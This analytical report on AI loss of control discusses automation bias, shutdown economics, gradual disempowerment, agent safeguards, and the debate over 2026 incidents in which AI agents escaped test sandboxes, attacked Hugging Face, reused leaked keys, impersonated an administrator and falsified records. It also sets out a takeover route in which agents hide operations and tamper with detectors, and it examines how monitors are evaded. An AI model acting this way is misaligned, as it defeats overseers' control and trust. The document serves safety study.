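Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, is a related problem. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 per cent of the cases right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right, and even the most experienced got only 45 per cent.

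Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They studied only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random to the two periods, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. AI can help doctors find more growths while it is running, but the result suggests that a clinic which loses its AI may not return to its earlier standard.

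Less checking is not always a sign of bias. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have stopped approving every step so that they could watch for the important ones. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors and count how many each group caught.

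### Why a working off switch may go unused

Even if a machine does not resist, the people in charge may leave it running, because stopping has a certain cost now and the harm is only a possibility. Suppose that stopping a service costs C and that the suspected fault, if it is real, will cause harm H. If stopping would prevent all of that harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault is greater than

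C ÷ H.

If stopping the service costs $200,000 and the fault could cause $10 million of harm, the company should stop the service when there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the fault is real. If stopping costs $2 million because the company has dismissed the staff who used to do the work by hand, it should wait until the chance is above 20 per cent. Investigators need time to become more certain, and any harm continues while they work.

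The person on duty may wait even longer than this, because a false alarm can damage their career, while a real failure mostly hurts the company. The rules may also leave it unclear who can order a stop. Toyota has long dealt with both problems by giving assembly workers a cord that can halt the production line. Workers are expected to pull the cord when they see a defect, so they don't have to prove that the stop was worth the money.

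Some systems also have no safe way to stop. Nobody can safely switch off an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air, and a hospital that turns off its drug-dosing software needs someone who can work out the doses. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that leaders in a national emergency are more likely to approve a shutdown of networks or power if they know the country can cope without them. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity. These would also help in a storm or a cyberattack, which makes them easier to justify than measures useful only against AI.

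### When institutions depend on AI

In an interview with Gardels in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, Harari says that pulling the plug can work "only on a very small scale". He accepts that people could shut down one agent that tried to launch nuclear missiles, but he is more worried about countless AI bureaucrats in armies, hospitals and schools. If people discovered after a few years that they had made a serious mistake, they could not shut down all the world's armies, hospitals and schools to correct it. He compares a promise to pull the plug on AI to an oil company promising, a century ago, to pull the plug on industry if pollution became dangerous.

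He is right that dependence can make a complete shutdown unacceptable, but people rarely need one. A hospital can turn off a faulty scheduling system and keep its scanners running. When many institutions use the same model, its developer may be able to correct a fault for all of them at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day.

A quick withdrawal doesn't always end the damage, however. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and the disruption to airlines and hospitals lasted for days. Although no AI agent caused this failure, it shows that repairing the damage can take much longer than stopping its cause when many institutions rely on one supplier.

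*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument about dependence. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people some influence even where they can't vote. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to use it, and they will have less reason to look after people. The effects can reinforce each other, since a company that employs few people can still spend its profits on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose influence over their future this way, without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an instruction.

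One objection is that people will still own and direct the AI systems. If the systems reliably do what their owners want, the danger is that a few people will hold power over everyone else. That would be very bad for most people, but it would not be a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the owners also compete with each other. An owner who insists on making decisions personally may lose to one who leaves them to a faster AI system, until owners have little say in what their systems do.

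People can also have influence without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work, but democracies protect their incomes because pensioners vote. States that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Some are dictatorships, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy at all. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' money less. They are less reassuring about a future in which AI also replaces the officials and soldiers who make those institutions work.

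The remaining objection is that a gradual change gives people years to notice and correct it, perhaps with help from AI. But in the formula, a low rate of harm over a long period can add up to as much as a high rate over a short one, and the time needed to stop may grow as institutions lose the staff who could do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues have described a plausible process, but nobody has shown how likely it is. Researchers could look for evidence in sectors that adopt AI early, checking whether managers still override the AI's decisions and whether the organisation could run without it.

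### Limits that companies can set in advance

Many of the remedies are ordinary engineering practices. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Their report sets out ten principles for managing agents. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If the accounting agent had been able to read the billing databases and propose corrections, but not make them, it could not have damaged the records, though it could still have run up the bill.

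Narrow permissions reduce the rate of harm, but they are hard to set precisely. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff tricked a company's AI assistant into copying confidential code to a GitHub account they controlled. The assistant had permission to use all of GitHub. Limiting it to a single account would have been safer, but someone would have had to update the permission whenever the work changed.

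Limits on spending and repeated attempts shorten the time it takes to stop a failure. They should be based on requests counted as they happen, because a limit that relies on billing data will act too late. Limits on each agent should be combined with a limit on total spending, since 1,000 agents that each spend $330 will together cost more than six times as much as the accounting agent did. Spending is also a poor measure of some kinds of harm, because a command that deletes a company's records may cost a fraction of a cent.

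For actions like that, the best protection is to make them reversible. A system can hold deleted files for a month before it erases them, or save an agent's emails as drafts until a person sends them. Databases can record every change so that staff can undo it. These measures also make it less disruptive to stop an agent halfway through a job, because a manager can put things back as they were.

Reversing an action requires knowing that it happened. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* classifies 137 incidents in which agents damaged systems, lost money or acted without permission. Agents deleted data or code in about half of them, and in about a fifth they corrupted data without anyone noticing at first. Cyera sells data protection and its published counts are not entirely consistent, so these shares are only a rough guide. Hidden corruption is harder to repair than deletion.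 If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the fault after 45, every remaining backup contains the error. Restoring an old copy also erases the valid changes made since.

A fault can also return after a repair. Mandiant's September report describes a software company whose AI coding assistant recommended a package that an attacker had tampered with. Malicious software spread to about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. The attacker also tampered with one of the company's own packages, which caused a second infection when another employee later downloaded it.

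### Automatic halts and emergency plans

Some failures are too fast or too large for one company to handle alone. Gruetzemacher's framework for managing such incidents covers only those in which people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all, so the accounting agent case would not qualify as a loss of control. The framework separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, which arise from how AI systems interact or from people's dependence on them. It further divides accidental incidents by speed and by how deeply institutions rely on the AI.

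| | Little reliance on the AI | Deep reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Weakened oversight that people can readily restore | "Slow capture", in which people lose skills and control over years |
| **Fast** | A cascade that outruns human oversight | Systems in several sectors reinforce each other's behaviour |

For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers like those in stock markets and nuclear reactors. At a single site, a circuit breaker might limit how many decisions a system can make each minute. National authorities could prepare to separate parts of a network, and governments could agree in advance on how to disconnect systems across borders. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. After a halt, the system should restart in a restricted mode until engineers have found the cause.

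Adversarial incidents call for deliberate steps, each of which officials authorise and keep in place until they have confirmed that the danger is over. Preparing these steps needs government approval and is politically difficult, but companies and regulators could install many circuit breakers now.

The distinction is useful in planning but may be hard to apply during an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, yet they pursued a goal, shared tools and worked around barriers. The framework leaves out detection and verification, although the choice of response depends on them. A cautious operator could first halt the system quickly and automatically in every case, then require evidence before restarting it.

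Circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, so they would not detect slow capture, in which no measurement changes suddenly. They also cause harm when they trip by mistake, and that harm could be catastrophic if they triggered an emergency shutdown of power and other essential infrastructure. Gruetzemacher considers them generally unsuitable for this most extreme measure because it could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

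### Learning from failures and near misses

The Singapore report now treats society's ability to withstand failures as a separate area of research, because a growing number of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough. Part of that ability is learning from other people's failures, which requires those people to report them.

Aviation has a good model for incident reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. As a result, investigators hear about many near misses that nobody else would have discovered.

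AI companies have weaker reasons to report. A company that discloses a near miss may lose customers, while its competitors benefit from the lesson. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury, so the accounting agent's case would not qualify.

A useful report on such a case would give the time of each step, because different delays have different remedies. "Under an hour" does not show whether staff spent most of that time unaware of the problem, arguing about it or looking for a way to cut off the agent. Reports should also include cases where a limit worked. If a limit halted a company's agent after 100 requests and a loss of $330, nobody outside the company would normally hear of it, although other companies could copy the limit.

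## What the incidents show about future loss of control

Most people who have studied the incidents of 2026 accept the main facts but disagree about what they imply for stronger systems. Some think the incidents are an early stage of something much worse, while others blame careless companies or see a hard but manageable engineering problem.

### The attack as a warning

In May 2026 the UN's scientific panel did not intend to present loss of control as a plausible danger. According to The Millennium Project (2026), a think tank that studies the future, Bengio said the panel's members worried much more about current harms, inequality and human rights, and resisted anything more hypothetical. In July the panel warned in its preliminary report that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported. In September the panel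 devoted its first thematic brief to the attack on Hugging Face.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two explanations in that brief. Its default explanation for the attack is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. Its more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, today's safeguards may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. It adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

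Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's three independent investigators, went much further in a personal essay published the same week as their report, calling the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. In the takeover she describes, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. They then recruit each newer model the company builds, and gain control of the company as its staff hand more of their work to AI. By that time, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems.

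Some of what happened in July resembles the start of this route. Agents passed unfinished work to later agents, and one group got back into OpenAI's systems with keys that an earlier group had left behind. But "more than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has defined the distance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes Level 2 as isolated or sporadic incidents, while Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The July agents did try to conceal their cheating, so the Level 2 rating is open to dispute.

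Cotra also predicts that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be capable of setting up such a hidden operation. Because this prediction is about capability, the absence of a known case would not refute it. A company could test it by challenging its agents to hide from its own security team.

### The attack as corporate misconduct

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's framing. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces the rules, a harmful shortcut is the logical result. They object that talk of misalignment treats a company's conduct as a technical mystery and shifts the blame to the software. They would rely on legal liability,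 which gives grounds for action without requiring anyone to accept contested claims about catastrophe. The panel had considered liability, but noted that courts would struggle to decide what caused a loss and what counts as reasonable care, and that one company might be unable to pay for a very large loss.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar charge in an interview for the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the attack, and that OpenAI benefits from talk of autonomous machines because such talk excuses the company and advertises its products.

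The charge of negligence is well supported because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue. The charge of advertising is weaker. In May, OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. Keeping quiet makes more sense for a company trying to avoid blame than for one seeking publicity for its agents' powers.

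In the Techdirt article, Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful comparison with people that makes good headlines and hides the important issues. The word suggests an agent that was once obedient and then rebelled, but most of the agents in these incidents were still trying to pass the test they had been given. Moody still takes the incidents seriously, and points out that the agents on the wiki impersonated its administrator by using an account name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced an identical-looking Latin one.

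Tucker and colleagues extend the objection to the agents' written reasoning and messages. They argue that this text shows only which words were plausible given the training data and the context, so nobody should infer intentions from it. Anthropic's experience supports some caution, because the company had to withdraw claims about Claude's beliefs that it had based on Claude's own words. The investigators relied on similar text to explain why agents joined the attack. Their account of what the agents did is much less exposed to this criticism, because a posted password works for anyone who reads it, whatever went on inside the model that posted it.

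The system did what OpenAI built it to do only in the sense that the agents' behaviour followed from their training and circumstances, which is also what the panel means by misalignment. The agents did not do what OpenAI wanted, because their instructions limited them to one specified flaw. As with Samuel's reply to Wiener, knowing who is responsible does not show engineers how to prevent the next harmful step.

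### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out a third view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic measures.

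Kapoor and Narayanan's main response to the incidents is *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree with security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. They do not consider the problem solved, because those methods will keep up with stronger agents only if companies invest in them. They think companies would do more good by spending an extra dollar on controlling agents from outside than on improving the agents' goals. They also favour making companies liable for what their agents do and building defences against specific dangers, of which hacking is now among the most urgent.

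Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in their original essay they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single area such as hacking. The admission about development and testing matters most for their theory. Slow adoption protects a hospital that takes years to install an AI system, but it doesn't protect a company from an unreleased model that attacks its computers from a laboratory.

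They still see support for their expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible well before it causes serious harm, because the agents of 2026 were "incompetent at hiding their traces" and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. Cotra draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same attack. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader and seldom thought about human investigators, so their openness is weak evidence of how well they could hide from people. She adds that the investigators found the falsified records only on the second-to-last day of their work.

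AISI's hacking exercise in July offers a little evidence about how well agents can hide their actions from people. The most troublesome agent edited its public messages when someone challenged it, but its use of Tor, software that hides where a connection comes from, had already alerted AISI. This one case favours Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but it can't settle the dispute because an agent that hides successfully doesn't appear in any incident report.

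In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sudden break, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. In a note that September, he wrote that people don't need to check every task, but that they need enough points in the whole process at which they can intervene. A fully automatic research loop could remove those points, so he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power.

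That exception may matter soon. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human institutions to slow the effects of AI, but they now want society's ability to withstand failures to become a central defence.

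### Agents or their surroundings

To see how much the agents and their surroundings each contribute to an incident, researchers can hold one constant and change the other.

In AISI's July exercise, all seven models had an open internet connection, so their surroundings were nearly the same. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs, while the other six models together did so in about 1 per cent (1 of 79). The internet connection alone can't explain that difference. The comparison is rough because the runs were not fully independent.

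OpenAI's later experiments changed the surroundings instead, and ChatGPT's usual settings reduced break-ins, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also points to the surroundings, since all four of the company's incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other runs, and found no other case as severe. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because many of those agents may have had no way out. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million records that the first search flagged, and it could have overlooked the same things as the agents it was checking.

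Both causes are therefore real, and in Bouke's model a company gains as much by halving the number of escape attempts as by halving the share that succeed. The choice between them depends mostly on cost until a stronger AI model arrives. Suppose agents try to escape in 20 per cent of runs and a barrier stops 99 per cent of the attempts, so they escape in 0.2 per cent of runs. If a stronger model tries as often but gets past the same barrier half the time, it will escape in 10 per cent of runs, and the company must either build a better barrier or train the model to try far less often. Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for outside controls depends on how well barriers work as models improve.

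### Whether July's safeguards will hold

The clearest recent evidence about barriers comes from the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network AISI has built, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July attack, never broke through it. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in every completed run, without human help. In April, a model had only just completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the harder test to last "for a lot longer".

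Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. If each attempt had the same chance of success, and that chance was below about 78 per cent, the probability of 12 successes out of 12 would be less than 5 per cent. This estimate applies only to the conditions of the test, which favoured the model. AISI had turned off the safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

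AISI also told the models to attack, so the result measures what they can do, not what they would try. Still, a company that tested its defences against GPT-5.6 Sol can't assume those defences would stop the next model. Defenders can use stronger models too, if they have access. Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models against the July attackers and had to rely on Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

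Unlike a barrier, a monitor doesn't have to stop an agent, only alert someone who can, so it might still work on a model that can break into almost anything. It fails if the agent learns to act without leaving signs that the monitor recognises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from a model with a severe hidden misalignment that affected all its behaviour. It lists a sudden change in capabilities as one way its assessment could be wrong.

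METR reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

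That conclusion becomes less reassuring with each stronger model. An argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm has to be made again for its successor, whereas one based on good safeguards might still apply. The Astra results show how quickly an argument based on limited ability can become outdated. They don't refute METR's finding about July, because they concern another company's models and test hacking when nobody is monitoring the models.

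A company can't avoid the problem by keeping its strongest models internal, since most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon may have seen systems that outsiders have not, but one resignation does not show how many colleagues agree.

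Personal estimates of catastrophe are even weaker evidence. Franzen also notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but that number did not come from an experiment. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress or kill others. AISI's December result is also relevant to that fear, because a model that breaks into a network when told to would be useful to a criminal.

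### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Nobody can safely wait for a severe loss of control to find out which models are prone to it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, therefore tried to predict failures from cheaper tests. They scored 13 models on three factors: misaligned motive (M), the capability to do harm (C), and the ability to evade monitoring (E). They then multiplied these into one score,

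score = M × C × E.

Multiplying the factors means that a model scores low if any one factor is low, and that models with the same score can require different precautions, as these invented figures show.

| | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.064 |
| Model B, once it evades monitoring as well as A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.256 |

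Model B's score is low only because the monitoring is good, so a company using the model would need to watch for any improvement in its ability to evade that monitoring.

Huang and colleagues compared the scores with what the models did in 400 simulated cases that tested for behavior such as undermining a rival agent or pursuing a hidden aim. They counted a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57, so the score explained about a third of the variation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

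The study is a useful start, but it covers only 13 models, five of them from the Qwen family, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The researchers also built each scenario from the same kinds of behaviour that their tests measured, so they have shown that some tests predict other tests, which is a weaker result than predicting what happens in ordinary use. A better check would be to score the models involved in the 2026 incidents and see whether Mythos 5 stands out as it did in AISI's runs.

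Tests can mislead in either direction, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, or worse when it mistakes a real network for part of an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a separate AISI investigation both examined Mythos 5's behaviour. Their explanations of why newer models did better differ, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, in which case the improvement should carry over to ordinary work, and the other is awareness of being tested, in which case it may disappear there.

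Developers could learn more by sampling the records of agents doing real jobs, where there are fewer signs of a test for a model to detect. Few such records are public, and even Anthropic's search of 481 million records covered mainly tests and training.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should not build the most dangerous kind of agent, one that is fully autonomous. Its four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. The paper describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model only produces text. At the next three, it chooses between set paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs its own code beyond limits that people set in advance.

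"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how giving up more control to an AI agent affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but it also makes the agent's mistakes harder to contain and gives an attacker more to exploit. The paper cites a false alarm in 1980 as a warning. Computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The paper finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. It reaches this judgement by reasoning from earlier research and product descriptions, and does not measure how risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next.

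Restricting AI systems' autonomy has drawbacks. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless taxis, which would be useless if passengers had to specify every action and dangerous if the cars had to consult someone before braking. The problem is milder in office work. If an agent takes 300 steps and a person spends 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 100 minutes, and a bored reviewer may catch few mistakes.

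These examples count against requiring approval for every action, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demand that. They accept partly autonomous systems. A taxi that brakes by itself but can't rewrite its own speed limit is one example. The harder cases are tasks such as open-ended research, where nobody can foresee what code an agent will need. Supporters of more general AI hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over those systems too. If only one company follows this advice, it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, and Anthropic's staff preferred the more persistent version of Mythos 5.

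It is also hard to say which agents a ban would cover. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run new code, and a sandbox keeps them below the top level of autonomy. When OpenAI's sandboxes failed in July, agents meant to work within set limits became, in practice, fully autonomous. A workable rule would therefore have to specify what agents may not change without a person's consent, starting with their own permissions, the monitors that watch them and the training of their successors.
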